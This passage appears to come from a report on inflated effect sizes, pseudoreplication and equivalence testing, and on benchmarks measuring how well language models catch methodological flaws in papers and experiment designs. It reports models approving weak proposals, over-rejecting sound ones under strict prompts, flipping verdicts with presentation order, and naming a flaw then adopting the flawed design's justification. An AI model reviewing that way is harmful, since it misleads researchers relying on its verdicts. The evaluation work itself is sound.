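Dividing by the standard deviation of the changes can also inflate an effect size. Suppose ten students take the reading test before and after a course. Their scores have a standard deviation of 6 both times, the average gain is 6 points, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8. The gains then have a standard deviation of 6 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) ≈ 3.8. Dividing by 3.8 gives an effect of 1.6 instead of 1.0. The effect is larger because the students improved by similar amounts, not because they moved further within the usual range of scores. Kadlec and colleagues found two meta-analyses that had used this denominator and interpreted the result as the size of the effect.

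A before-and-after effect can also be too large because it leaves out the control group. In one study of young footballers that Kadlec and colleagues discuss, sprint times fell by 1.38 standard deviations with strength training, but they also fell by 0.79 without it. Comparing the two groups directly gives an effect of 0.5.

### Why significant results from small studies are too large

Even with the right denominator, a small study can mislead if people look only at its significant results. Suppose the true effect is d = 0.2 and each group has 20 people. The standard error of d is about √(1/20 + 1/20) = 0.316. With 38 degrees of freedom, a result is significant at the usual threshold only if t is at least 2.02, so the estimated d must be at least 2.02 × 0.316 = 0.64. Every significant estimate in the right direction is therefore at least 3.2 times the true effect, even if the researchers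 made no mistakes.

Gelman and Carlin (2014) describe this problem in *Beyond Power Calculations* by imagining many repeats of a study with the same design. They calculate the power, the type S error rate (the share of significant estimates with the wrong sign), and the exaggeration ratio, or type M error. The exaggeration ratio is the average absolute value of the significant estimates divided by the true effect.

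By their formula, about 92 of 1,000 repeats of the example would be significant, 86 in the right direction and 6 in the wrong one. Power is therefore about 9%, and the type S error rate is about 6%. The exaggeration ratio is about 4, so the average significant estimate is close to 0.8, which a reader would call a "large" effect when the true effect is "small". The ratio is about 2.5 with 17% power, about 1.4 with 50%, and 1.12 with 80%.

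A sample of thousands can still be far too small to measure a small effect. Gelman and Carlin discuss a 2007 study by Kanazawa with 2,972 respondents, in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, against 48% for other parents. The difference of 8 percentage points had a p-value of 0.015, which corresponds to 2.43 standard errors, so the standard error was 8 / 2.43 = 3.3 points. A difference therefore had to be at least about 6.5 points to be significant. Known influences on the sex ratio at birth mostly shift it by less than 2 points, and Gelman and Carlin expected any real effect of attractiveness to be well under 1 point. If the true difference were 1 point, significant estimates would be 8 times too large on average, and 19% of them would have the wrong sign. If it were 0.3 points, they would be 25 times too large on average.

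Low power is also common in medicine. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimated a median power of 13% for the randomised trials it examined, which implies an exaggeration ratio of about 2.9. For tests of language software, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) showed that statistically significant differences between two models exaggerate the true difference more when the test set is smaller, the true difference is smaller, or the models agree on fewer items.

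An inflated estimate can then ruin the next study. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) gives the example of a small trial with a hazard ratio of 0.65, meaning that patients on the drug have the bad outcome at 65% of the control group's rate. The researchers use this figure to plan a trial with 500 patients, but the true ratio is 0.92. The number of bad outcomes a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the ratio's logarithm, so they would need about 27 times as many as they planned for. The second trial detects no effect, and people conclude that the first result failed to replicate. An assistant asked to choose a sample size should therefore not simply use the effect from a small pilot study.

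Statisticians disagree about whether to calculate the exaggeration ratio for individual studies. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, prefers methods that correct for selection, or teaching people about the critical effect size, which is the smallest estimate that could have been significant (0.64 in the example above). In a reply on the same page, Gelman says the ratio helps people understand how selecting significant results affects estimates, and he still recommends using it regularly. He rarely calculates it in his own work because he rarely selects results that way. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, the journal version of Lakens's criticism, accepts the measures for teaching and for discussing studies that did not follow good practice.

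The critical effect size is the safer starting point for an assistant because it requires no guess about the true effect. The exaggeration ratio does require one, and a sceptic can make any significant result look greatly exaggerated by assuming a small enough effect. Gelman and Carlin recommend trying a range of plausible effects based on outside evidence. Using the study's own estimate as the true effect would add no information, and published estimates may be inflated too. The assistant also should not divide an estimate by the ratio to correct it, because the ratio is an average over hypothetical studies and any single estimate may be inflated by more or less.

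### When a small study finds nothing

In the example with 20 people per group, about 91% of studies would miss a real effect. Reading such a result as proof of no effect is the opposite mistake, and the University of Oxford estimates that it occurs in about 50% of research papers and conference presentations.

Suppose the new reading course had raised scores by 3 points instead of 6, with ten students in each group and the same standard deviation. The p-value would be 0.28, and the 95% interval would run from −2.6 to 8.6 points, so the data would be compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of more than one standard deviation. An assistant that wrote "the course had no effect" would be making a claim that the data don't support.

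Equivalence testing can support a claim of no meaningful effect. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “non-significant” results*, recommend two one-sided tests. The researcher first decides which differences are too small to matter, such as those under 2 points in either direction. One test is then used to check whether the data rule out a loss of 2 points or more, and the other to check whether they rule out a gain of 2 points or more. Both tests succeed at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and 2. Here the interval runs from −1.7 to 7.7, so the result is inconclusive. If the course truly made no difference, the study would need about 155 students per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

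Dwivedi and Soni handle this point well in the few-shot study, saying that the non-significant gains for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini do not show that examples are useless. Lakens, in *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, suggests searching a paper for "p > 0.05" and reading the conclusion beside it. An assistant can easily do this with a draft, but it should look at the interval before objecting, because a non-significant result with a narrow interval around zero can be good evidence that the effect is negligible.

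### Repeated measurements counted as independent

A spreadsheet can have many more rows than independent observations. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) gives the example of ten rats, five per group, that each perform the same coordination test on three days. If the analyst treats all 30 scores as independent, the t-test has 15 + 15 − 2 = 28 degrees of freedom, and t = 2.1 gives p = 0.045. There are only ten rats, so the correct number is 5 + 5 − 2 = 8, and the same t gives p = 0.069. The t statistic is probably too large as well, because three similar scores from one rat make the average look more precise than it is.

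The design effect measures this loss of information. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, gives it as 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the average number of measurements per unit and ρ is the correlation between measurements of the same unit. Dividing the total number of measurements by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In another of Lazic's examples, two rats have ten measurements each, with a correlation of 0.83. The design effect is 1 + 0.83 × 9 = 8.5, so the 20 measurements contain about as much information as 2.4 independent ones. Treating all 20 as independent gives a p-value of 0.00000027 for a difference from the population's true mean. Averaging each rat's measurements first gives a p-value of 0.29.

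Even a modest correlation causes many false positives. Lazic cites a calculation for two groups of ten observations with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, as might happen if each group came from a single litter. The variance of each group's mean is 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7 times as large as with independent observations. But the test estimates this variance from the spread within each group, and because related animals differ less from one another, the estimate is only 0.7 times the independent value. The t statistic is therefore √(3.7 / 0.7) = 2.3 times too large on average, and 37% of comparisons with no true difference are significant instead of 5%.

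Using the spread within one animal as the denominator also inflates d. In the two-rat example, the standard deviation is 4.1 within a rat and 10 across the population. A difference of 5 points gives d = 1.2 with the within-rat standard deviation and 0.5 with the population standard deviation.

The same problem arises when researchers run a language model several times on the same questions. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) notes that one well-known index ran the 30 problems of a mathematics test ten times per model. Suppose a new version of a model fails five problems that the old one solved and solves two that the old one failed. An exact test gives p = 0.45. If each version repeats its own answers on every run, running the test ten times adds no information, but counting every run raises the counts to 50 and 20 and lowers the p-value to about 0.0005. More runs would keep lowering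 it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this by treating each prompt, with all its paraphrases and generated answers, as a single unit. For one measurement, counting every row separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

These mistakes are common in biology. Lazic found clear cases in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected them in another 36%. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) found them in 46% of a random sample of animal experiments that treated parents and measured their offspring. Meta-analyses can have the same fault. The strength-training paper that reported an effect of 14.1 also treated 85 effect sizes from 15 studies as independent, although 36 of them came from one study. After Kadlec and colleagues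 corrected this and the other errors, the correlation between strength and sprint gains shrank from 0.77 to 0.56, and its confidence interval became almost three times as wide.

Whether repeated measurements count as independent depends partly on the research question. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, a reply to the 2018 survey, points out that repeated measurements of one mouse mislead when the study aims to describe more than that mouse. An assistant should therefore ask what the user wants to generalise to before objecting to repeated measurements.

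The usual remedy is to average the repeats for each rat or question and analyse the averages, or to use a model that includes the grouping. Neither makes up for having very few units. According to *GYROval*, cluster-robust standard errors, a common correction, need about 50 groups to work well. With only 11 to 20, tests that should produce 5% false positives produce 8% to 12%.

### Three consistency checks

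An assistant can find many of these errors from summary statistics alone, but each of the following checks can raise a false alarm.

- **d against t and p.** For two independent groups of n observations each, t = d × √(n / 2). The reading test passes, since 1.0 × √(10 / 2) = 2.24. The formula misleads when the same people or items appear in both conditions. In the before-and-after example, d is 1.0 but the correct paired t is 5.0, because each student serves as their own control. Dwivedi and Soni also used the same articles in both conditions, but that can't rescue the d of 2.14. Even if the two sets of results were perfectly opposed, pairing would only lower t from 21 to 15.

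- **Standard deviation against range.** The standard deviation of n observations can't be smaller than (highest − lowest) / √(2(n − 1)). For the baseline reading scores, the limit is (59 − 41) / √18 = 4.2, so the true value of 6 passes and the standard error of 1.9 fails. A standard error mislabelled as a standard deviation always fails this check if the two extremes are correct and the scores are not all identical. The check misleads if someone enters the limits of the scale instead of the observed extremes. With 0 and 100, the limit becomes 23.6, and the correct standard deviation of 6 looks impossible.

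- **Sample size against interval width.** In a large sample, the standard deviation is about √n × (upper limit − lower limit) / 3.92, using the 95% interval for a mean. This is the calculation that gave 0.46 for Llama 3.1 8B. It misleads when the interval already allows for repeated measurements. Suppose a model gives 200 right-or-wrong answers, ten to each of 20 questions, with a correlation of one third between answers to the same question. The design effect is 4, so a correct interval is twice as wide as the simple formula expects. A true standard deviation of 0.46 would then appear to be 0.92, which is impossible for such answers, although the interval is right.

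## How often models find errors when asked to review

When someone asks a model to look for errors, reported detection rates range from almost 0% to almost 100%. The tests differ in what the model reads, where the errors come from, and what counts as finding one. Very few tests include a faulty baseline or an inflated effect size, so most of the evidence is about research errors in general.

### Errors in published papers

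Models have had some of their lowest scores on real errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes SPOT, a collection of 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged, 59 in published corrections and 32 in retractions. A typical paper had about 13,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 18 images. Each model received a whole paper and had to list every serious error with its location. If the location was right, a model judge checked whether the model had described the known error.

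Son and colleagues report recall (the share of known errors that a model found) and precision (the share of its objections that matched a known error). OpenAI's o3 was the best of ten models, with 21.1% recall and 6.1% precision. Gemini 2.5 Pro came next with 10.1% recall, and no other model's recall exceeded 6%. All ten models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

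Precision was low partly because the scoring counted every objection outside the list of 91 known errors as false. o3's figures imply that it raised roughly three or four objections per paper, but the papers contain an average of only 1.1 known errors. At that rate, its precision would have been about 30% even if it had found all 91. Son and colleagues argue that unlisted errors were rare, because experts who examined some of the objections found only one genuine error outside the list.

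Other evidence suggests that published papers contain many uncorrected errors. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker built on GPT-5 on 2,500 papers from leading AI venues. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. The researchers then examined all 316 mistakes flagged in 60 of these papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, but the researchers rated 86 as potentially substantive. They chose the 60 only from papers in which the checker had flagged something substantive, so its precision on other papers may differ.

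The gap between 6% and 83% probably reflects a newer model as well as a different scoring rule, since Bianchi and colleagues judged each objection on its merits instead of comparing it with a list. Because this method can't measure how many errors the checker missed, they also planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that team members had co-written. The checker found 60.0% of the planted errors.

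### Planted errors

Testers who plant errors in papers know where the errors are, but they also determine how hard they are to find. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) deliberately used errors that were hard to find. The researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro identify the main claims of machine learning papers and rewrite passages to undermine them. The models then discarded any error they estimated a reviewing model would find more than about 20% of the time. Finally, each model searched the altered papers for its own remaining errors, and the researchers removed the ones it found, which were about half. These steps left 7% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini's.

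In their final test, Xi and colleagues gave five models 713 papers with one planted error each. A model could return up to ten passages, ranked by how serious the error seemed. GPT-5 did best. Its top-ranked passage contained the planted error 9.0% of the time, its top three 19.2%, and its top ten 39.1%. These scores understate how often the models would catch a typical planted error, because Xi and colleagues had already removed the errors that models found easily.

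*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI systems on ten psychology papers containing 100 deliberate errors. Models quickly found the basic errors Litvak wrote at first, so Litvak replaced them with subtler ones, many made by deleting text. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the final 100, the most of any system, and a commercial tool called Reviewer3 caught 30, the fewest. Together, the systems caught 93.

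The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the preregistration details (a public record of the plan made before the study) and a statement that the paper reported all measures and exclusions. No system's review raised the possibility that the researchers had left something out. An unmeasured baseline can be the same kind of omission.

Two other tests from 2026 have similar top scores. The best reviewer in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found 71.6% of the errors planted in papers from eight fields. Of 40 planted errors checked manually, 33 were judged valid, five ambiguous and two not errors, so even a perfect reviewer might not reach 100%. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers. The best system found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine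 learning. The three strongest systems still found between 57% and 73% of the errors designed to be subtle, such as a slightly altered decimal.

Zubeldia and colleagues also had each system review the papers without planted errors, and used model judges and automatic checks to assess the objections. For most systems, fewer than 10% of these objections were clearly false. This is a share of objections, whereas the false alarm rate is a share of sound analyses. For example, their own reviewer, Skepthical, raised 106 objections to the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, and 3 were clearly false, so at most 3 of the 15 papers (20%) drew a clearly false objection. But Skepthical raised about seven objections per paper, so a paper without a planted error may still contain errors.

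Objections to mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of such objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. Users should therefore ask to see the calculation when an assistant disputes a formula.

### Verdicts on whether a design is sound

In some tests, the model only has to give a verdict. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned 1,099 machine learning submissions into research proposals by removing the results. Conference reviewers had scored 458 of the papers low for soundness and 641 high. Twelve models judged each proposal twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with instructions to reject it unless the idea and design were clearly strong. In the table, the hit rate is the share of low-scoring proposals that a model rejected, whether or not it named the right flaw. The false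 alarm rate is the share of high-scoring proposals it rejected.

| | Ordinary request: hit rate | Ordinary request: false alarm rate | Strict request: hit rate | Strict request: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 26% | 8% | 80% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% | 3% | 72% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 1% | 39% | 24% |

With the ordinary request, the models approved 74% of the weak proposals on average. The strict request made them reject far more proposals, but it didn't help the average model tell weak ones from sound ones. On average, the share of weak proposals rejected exceeded the share of sound proposals rejected by 18 percentage points with the ordinary request and 16 with the strict one. A rule based only on proposal length had a gap of 22 points. The strict request widened the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 from 25 to 39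 points, but it made GPT-5.4 reject every proposal, which reduced its gap to zero.

Most of the extra rejections under the strict request were probably mistakes, rather than responses to flaws the conference reviewers had missed. When Ho and colleagues tested proposals from papers that had also won a prominent place at the conference, the models still rejected 61% of them on average.

The conference reviewers had seen the results and the models had not, which could also explain the models' misses. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without results. With the ordinary request, the models approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound, so the reviewers' extra information does not explain most of the misses.

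*Beyond Sycophancy* (Furtmann and Gerard, 2026) tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on short excerpts describing the methods of clinical studies. Ten excerpts had one major flaw each, and each was paired with a matching version without the flaw. The models endorsed a flawed excerpt as sound in only 3 of 2,100 responses, but they often recommended major revision of the versions without the flaw. Through the API, Anthropic's models did this 14.5% of the time and OpenAI's 48.8%. Both rates were substantially higher in the companies' consumer products, Claude and ChatGPT.

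These false alarm rates greatly affect how often a recommendation of major revision is correct. Suppose one excerpt in ten is flawed and a model recommends major revision of every flawed one. Only 19% of its recommendations would concern flawed excerpts if its false alarm rate were 48.8%, compared with 43% if the rate were 14.5%.

The 3 in 2,100 figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used only ten flawed excerpts and collected 210 responses to each. Repeated responses to one excerpt are little evidence of how models handle other flaws. If the models had a blind spot for one in five flaws of this kind, a random sample of ten would include none of those flaws 11% of the time. A model could also avoid endorsing an excerpt without identifying what was wrong with it.

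Furtmann and Gerard found that confident users did not persuade the models to approve flawed methods, contrary to their expectation. When the request expressed high confidence or appealed to authority, the models were somewhat more likely to recommend major revision of a clean twin, although the overall effect of wording was not statistically significant.

### Why the rates range so widely

Document length is one likely reason, since a full paper contains many more statements to check than a methods excerpt, and a model may need to connect passages many pages apart. But length can't explain everything, because models approved most of the weak proposals used by Ho and colleagues, which are also much shorter than papers.

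How obvious the flaw is seems to matter more. Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and replaced the datasets and measures with ones from an unrelated field, so the experiments could no longer test the hypothesis. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The same model had approved 35% of the proposals that reviewers considered weak. A model can therefore score near 100% on a test with glaring planted flaws and still miss about a third of real ones.

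Planted errors may also be easier to find because when a tester changes one number or sentence, the rest of the paper often still reflects the original, and the model can catch the contradiction. A researcher who misunderstands a method, by contrast, usually describes it consistently throughout. The procedure of Xi and colleagues reduces this difference by allowing changes in several places, but Litvak notes that nobody knows how well planted errors represent those in real papers.

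How often models find errors also depends on what they are asked to do. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) planted flaws in the reasoning of nearly 150 papers and asked models for ordinary reviews. They compared what the models wrote about soundness in reviews of the sound and flawed versions, and concluded that the models failed to detect the flaws. A general review also has to discuss novelty, clarity and importance. Xi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 13 short papers in which GPT-4 struggled to find errors when asked for a review but did better when asked specifically to look for them. The task is even easier when a model is told that one of two versions is flawed, as in the test by Ebadian and colleagues.

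Models also differ widely on the same material. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models a one-sentence prompt to write a referee report on each astrophysics paper. GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the planted errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. A 978-line prompt raised Claude's rate to 53.3% and Gemini's to 37.3%, but GPT-5.5 barely improved, to 61.3%. Gemini's 11.9% therefore reflects the short prompt as well as the model.

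Small models trained specifically for reviewing did far worse. For *PaperAudit-Bench*, Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026) planted errors in machine learning papers to test whether models can detect problems spread across a long text. Zubeldia and colleagues tried the PaperAudit-Bench detector on their own material. The detector, which uses an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, found 2.3% of the errors in astrophysics and 2.8% in machine learning, so training a model to write or check reviews does not by itself make it good at finding errors.

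Newer models generally do better, although the tests differ too much to show a precise trend. Xi and colleagues first tried Claude Sonnet 3.7, but it frequently found no errors, so they replaced it with Sonnet 4.5. In Litvak's test, however, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 errors and the older Opus 4.6 caught 59, a difference small enough to be chance.

Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. A single run of o3 found 18.4% of the SPOT errors on average, while four runs together found 37.8%. (The 18.4% is slightly below the recall of 21.1% because Son and colleagues calculated the two separately.) Litvak's ranking could also favour systems that object more often, because Litvak did not check whether comments that didn't match a planted error were correct. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, or about seven for every planted error it caught, and Reviewer3 made 125, or about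 four per error.

### Faulty baselines and inflated effects in these tests

SPOT's category for missing controls and misreported protocols contains only two errors. o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet found neither in eight runs each. This is the closest any of these full-paper tests comes to a separate hit rate for missing baselines. It is very weak evidence, because a model that could find half of all such errors would still miss both of these a quarter of the time.

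Four more SPOT errors involve misused statistical values or unsuitable tests, which could include using a standard error as a standard deviation. o3 found 45.7% of them per run on average and 88.4% over four runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 15.2% per run, and GPT-4.1 found none. These percentages are also very uncertain because there are only four errors, but they suggest that o3 was better at checking reported statistics than at noticing problems with the experiment itself.

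Zubeldia and colleagues provide stronger evidence on numerical errors. Their examples include swapped digits and percentages that add up to more than 100. The best system in each field found 91.1% of the numerical errors. In astrophysics, that system was a coding agent that wrote its own Python checks. A similar check could show that a Cohen's d is incompatible with its t statistic, although none of the listed examples involves an effect size. The test excludes missing controls and the adequacy of experiments because correct answers are harder to establish for them.

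The checker built by Bianchi and colleagues has a similar limit. It looks for wrong calculations, so it could in principle catch the d of 10.98 in the few-shot prompting study. But its instructions exclude comments on experimental design, so an invented control group with plausible values and correct arithmetic might pass.

Other tests include related problems but don't isolate degenerate baselines or inflated effect sizes. The experimental errors in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* include reversed causality, misinterpreted results and p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one is significant. The error planted in one of Litvak's papers removed a statistical transformation needed for a meta-analysis, which could affect the effect sizes. FLAWS puts 97 of its 713 errors in a broad category for incorrect or incomplete analysis, but has no specific category for baselines. Ho and colleagues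 plan to plant missing baselines in a future version of their test.

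## Seeing a flaw but giving it too little weight

An assistant can notice a flaw and still accept the result. Given the reading test with ten invented baseline scores of 50, it might list "no variation in the baseline" as the fourth of six limitations and then conclude that the new course had a very large effect. A tester who only counts mentions would mark this as a success, but the user would still be misled about the size of the effect. To measure whether models give a flaw enough weight, a test has to require a verdict that depends on it.

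### Building the pairs

Ebadian and colleagues did this with 1,858 pairs of experiment designs. They drew on 981 papers, most from 2025, that three leading machine learning conferences had selected for talks or spotlights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 screened the papers using criteria that included a testable hypothesis and at least two concrete experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 then reconstructed the experiment designs and made a copy of each with one small edit that introduced a flaw.

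Further model checks removed a pair unless it met these conditions:

- The sound version matches the paper and makes sense on its own.
- The edit departs from what the researchers did, and doesn't just describe another variant that they also tested.
- Someone following the edited design would run a different experiment.
- A reader can detect the flaw without seeing the paper.
- No odd wording gives away which version is the altered one.

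A difficulty filter also removed easy pairs. The flaws fall into eight categories, of which "unfair comparison" and "degenerate comparison" are the closest to faulty baselines. The overall scores combine all eight, so they don't measure the hit rate for faulty baselines alone.

In the main test, a model reads the research question, the hypothesis and both designs, and chooses the design that is "more methodologically sound". Nobody tells it that one design has been altered. It gets credit only if it chooses the sound design in both presentation orders. Opus 5 scored highest of the 22 models, at 77.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

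### Right in one order only

The order affected Opus 4.6 the most. It chose the sound design in 66% of its individual judgements, but in both orders for only 43% of pairs. Ebadian and colleagues report that it was right in exactly one order for 871 pairs (47%), which leaves about 10% where it was wrong both times.

| | Right in both orders | Right in one order | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 43% | 47% | 10% |
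| Coin toss for each judgement | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Always choosing the first design | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Opus 4.6 was wrong in both orders much less often than it would have been by guessing, so it had some ability to tell the designs apart. But the order often determined its answer anyway. GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each right in only one order for just 14% of pairs, so this isn't inevitable.

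A model that prefers whichever design comes first will sometimes be right by luck. To see whether luck explained the split results, Ebadian and colleagues examined 8,781 pairs of judgements, from 19 models, in which a model was right in one order and wrong in the other. Opus 4.7 compared the reasoning behind each correct choice with a description of the planted flaw. In 85.5% of cases the reasoning was an exact match, meaning that it identified which element had changed, how it had changed, and why the change did harm. In another 14.4% it identified the right element but gave a different reason, and in only eight cases it identified no flaw.

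For Opus 4.6, 801 of the 871 correct choices were exact matches. So for 43% of all the pairs in the test, about as many as it solved, the model explained the planted flaw correctly in one order but preferred the flawed design in the other.

Given the audit, a lack of statistical knowledge probably doesn't explain most of these errors. The audit is weaker evidence that models made the correct choices because of the flaw. When two designs differ in about 2% of their text, the change stands out, and a model that already leans towards the first design may look for something wrong with the second. The audit covers only correct choices, but Ebadian and colleagues also read the reasoning behind wrong ones and found that models often named the relevant problem, then dismissed it or ranked it below something less important. Accuracy also rose when they told models that one design was flawed, which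 suggests that some of the errors came from how the models approached the task.

### What tips the choice towards the flawed design

Two pairs from an early trial in the same project show how this happens. In that trial, four models judged each of 28 pairs three times.

One experiment tests a method for detecting whether one language model was made by further training another. It compares pairs of related models with pairs of unrelated ones. In the sound design, the researchers draw the unrelated pairs at random. In the flawed design, they pair only models from different families, to ensure "genuinely independent developmental lineages". This makes the comparison too easy, although it sounds more careful. Related models nearly always belong to the same family, so a method that only recognises families would get an excellent score without detecting whether one model was trained from the other.

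Opus 4.6 chose the flawed design in two of its three attempts. In one of them, it described this shortcut accurately and called it "a critical flaw". It then objected that random pairs might include a few related models, and chose the flawed design as "the more sound approach". It gave this objection more weight than the shortcut, even though mislabelling a few pairs would add some noise while the shortcut would invalidate the result.

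The other experiment tests whether a neural network can handle combinations of skills that researchers withheld from its training. The sound design keeps the total amount of training data the same however many combinations they withhold, while the flawed design fixes the amount for each remaining combination. In the flawed design, with 100 combinations and 1,000 examples of each, withholding 10 leaves 90,000 examples and withholding 50 leaves 50,000. The network may then do worse because it had less data.

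In its first attempt, Opus 4.6 called this a critical flaw. In the other two, which showed the flawed design first, it argued the opposite, and in one of them it described the shrinking data as "a natural consequence, not a confound". The flawed design came with the rationale that every task should get equal exposure, and Opus 4.6 adopted that rationale.

Ebadian and colleagues found the same habits in the main test. Models took added detail or openness as a sign of rigour, treated common practice as proof of validity, repeated the flawed design's own justification, and made opposite arguments when the order was switched. Sometimes they relied on their memory of the original paper or applied a real principle in the wrong direction.

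An assistant could accept a faulty baseline because the paper describes it precisely and openly. For example, a paper may state that "all 100 control runs used random seed 42", but the shared seed may be why the control cannot vary. An assistant that trusts common practice may accept a new optimizer's win over AdamW's default settings because many papers make that comparison. An assistant that repeats the justification it was given would accept Dwivedi and Soni's explanation for their Cohen's d of 10.98.

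These habits persist partly because they often give the right answer. In the trial, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the sound version of the training-data experiment every time, arguing in part that keeping the total fixed is standard practice. An assistant therefore shouldn't ignore convention, but it should be able to explain why the convention protects this result.

The models did much better on three pairs in the trial that concerned baselines directly. Two had a straw-man baseline, one of which was the 11-parameter limit described earlier, falsely justified as a matter of fairness. In the third, the researchers tuned their own method to the 128 test datasets and left four rival methods at their defaults. All four models chose the sound design in all three attempts on each pair, for a total of 36 correct choices out of 36. This suggests that a blatantly handicapped baseline is easy to recognise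 when a fair version stands beside it. But two of the pairs came from the same paper, and the models mentioned an "injected" flaw in their reasoning, so they had probably been told in the request to expect one.

### One design at a time

Users rarely give an assistant a sound version to compare with. To get closer to normal use, Ebadian and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs and had models score each design separately from 0 to 100. Each model scored each design three times, and it was correct on a pair if the sound version had the higher average.

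Every model scored 4 to 19 percentage points lower on single designs than when it compared the two designs side by side. Opus 5 was again the best, at 68.8%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.6%. These figures are not on the same scale as the 77.9%. Guessing would now score 50%, so Opus 5 was 18.8 points above chance. Opus 4.6 lost the fewest points, probably because the order of the designs can't bias a model that sees only one.

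A correct answer on this test may still not help a user. Suppose a model gives the sound version 85 and the flawed one 75. The ranking is correct, but the model's instructions described a score from 70 to 89 as "basically solid", so a user who had only the flawed design would see a 75 and go ahead. Under the same instructions, a design with an unfair comparison should score between 30 and 49. The size of the gap would show how much weight the model gave the flaw, whereas the ranking shows only that it noticed some difference.

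A model's results in side-by-side comparisons also poorly predict which flaws it will catch on its own. Ebadian and colleagues calculated the correlation between the pairs a model solved in one format and those it solved in the other, which ranged from 0.17 to 0.26 across models.

Models given an ordinary request likewise approved most of the weak machine learning proposals collected by Ho and colleagues. They also tried ScholarEval, a system that consults the research literature before scoring an idea. With a pass mark anywhere from 5 to 7, it approved nearly everything. With a pass mark of 8, on a subset of the proposals, it rejected 34.3% of the weak ones and 26.7% of the sound ones. Its scores did not clearly separate the two groups, even though it had consulted the literature.

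### Listing flaws by severity

An earlier test in the *Tampered ML* project gave much higher scores. Eight models each received 59 flawed designs, one at a time and without the sound versions. They had to list all the flaws they could find and rate each as critical, notable or minor. A model judge then checked whether they had listed the planted flaw as critical or notable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, at 86%, and GPT 5.4 had the highest, at 97%. Opus 4.6 scored 91%.

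Three of the 59 designs had a straw-man comparison as their planted flaw. Across the eight models, the flaw reached the top two groups in 121 of 132 attempts, or 92%. This is some of the most direct evidence on handicapped baselines. It is encouraging, but it comes from only three designs, two of them from the same paper.

The high scores don't reflect how many other problems the models placed in the top two groups. A model that called ten things "notable" in every design would have ten chances to include the planted flaw, and a user couldn't tell which of the ten mattered. The test didn't include the sound versions, so it provides no false alarm rate, and it didn't require a verdict. Opus 4.6's 91% and its 43% in the paired test come from different designs and tasks, but they suggest that a model can be good at listing serious flaws and poor at using them to choose between designs.

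The misses were also concentrated in a few designs. In one case, GPT 5.4 put the planted flaw in the top two groups in all six attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in none of its six, so rerunning Gemini would probably not have helped.

A concern placed high on the list may still not affect the recommendation. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that model reviewers of fabricated papers frequently raised integrity concerns and still gave scores high enough for acceptance.

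### Are the planted flaws real?

A model is right to give a planted flaw little weight if the flaw is harmless. Ebadian and colleagues therefore recruited 92 people with graduate-level training in machine learning to review 210 pairs of designs. Each pair had one reviewer, who first chose the better design without knowing which had been altered. The reviewer then saw the planted flaw and judged whether it was valid, meaning real and serious enough to make the original clearly better.

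The reviewers judged 166 of the 210 pairs valid and 27 ambiguous, and rejected 17. The sample deliberately included many pairs that strong models had got wrong. After correcting for this, an estimated 86% of pairs in the whole test are valid, with a 95% interval from 81% to 91%.

The doubtful pairs make the models look somewhat worse than they are. Among the pairs that GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 had all failed, reviewers judged only 66% valid, compared with 93% of those that at least two of the three had solved. Applying the reviewers' rates to each group removes about 250 pairs and raises the three models' average score from 69% on the full test to 74%. All three models would still fail about 190 valid pairs, so invalid pairs explain some of the errors but not most.

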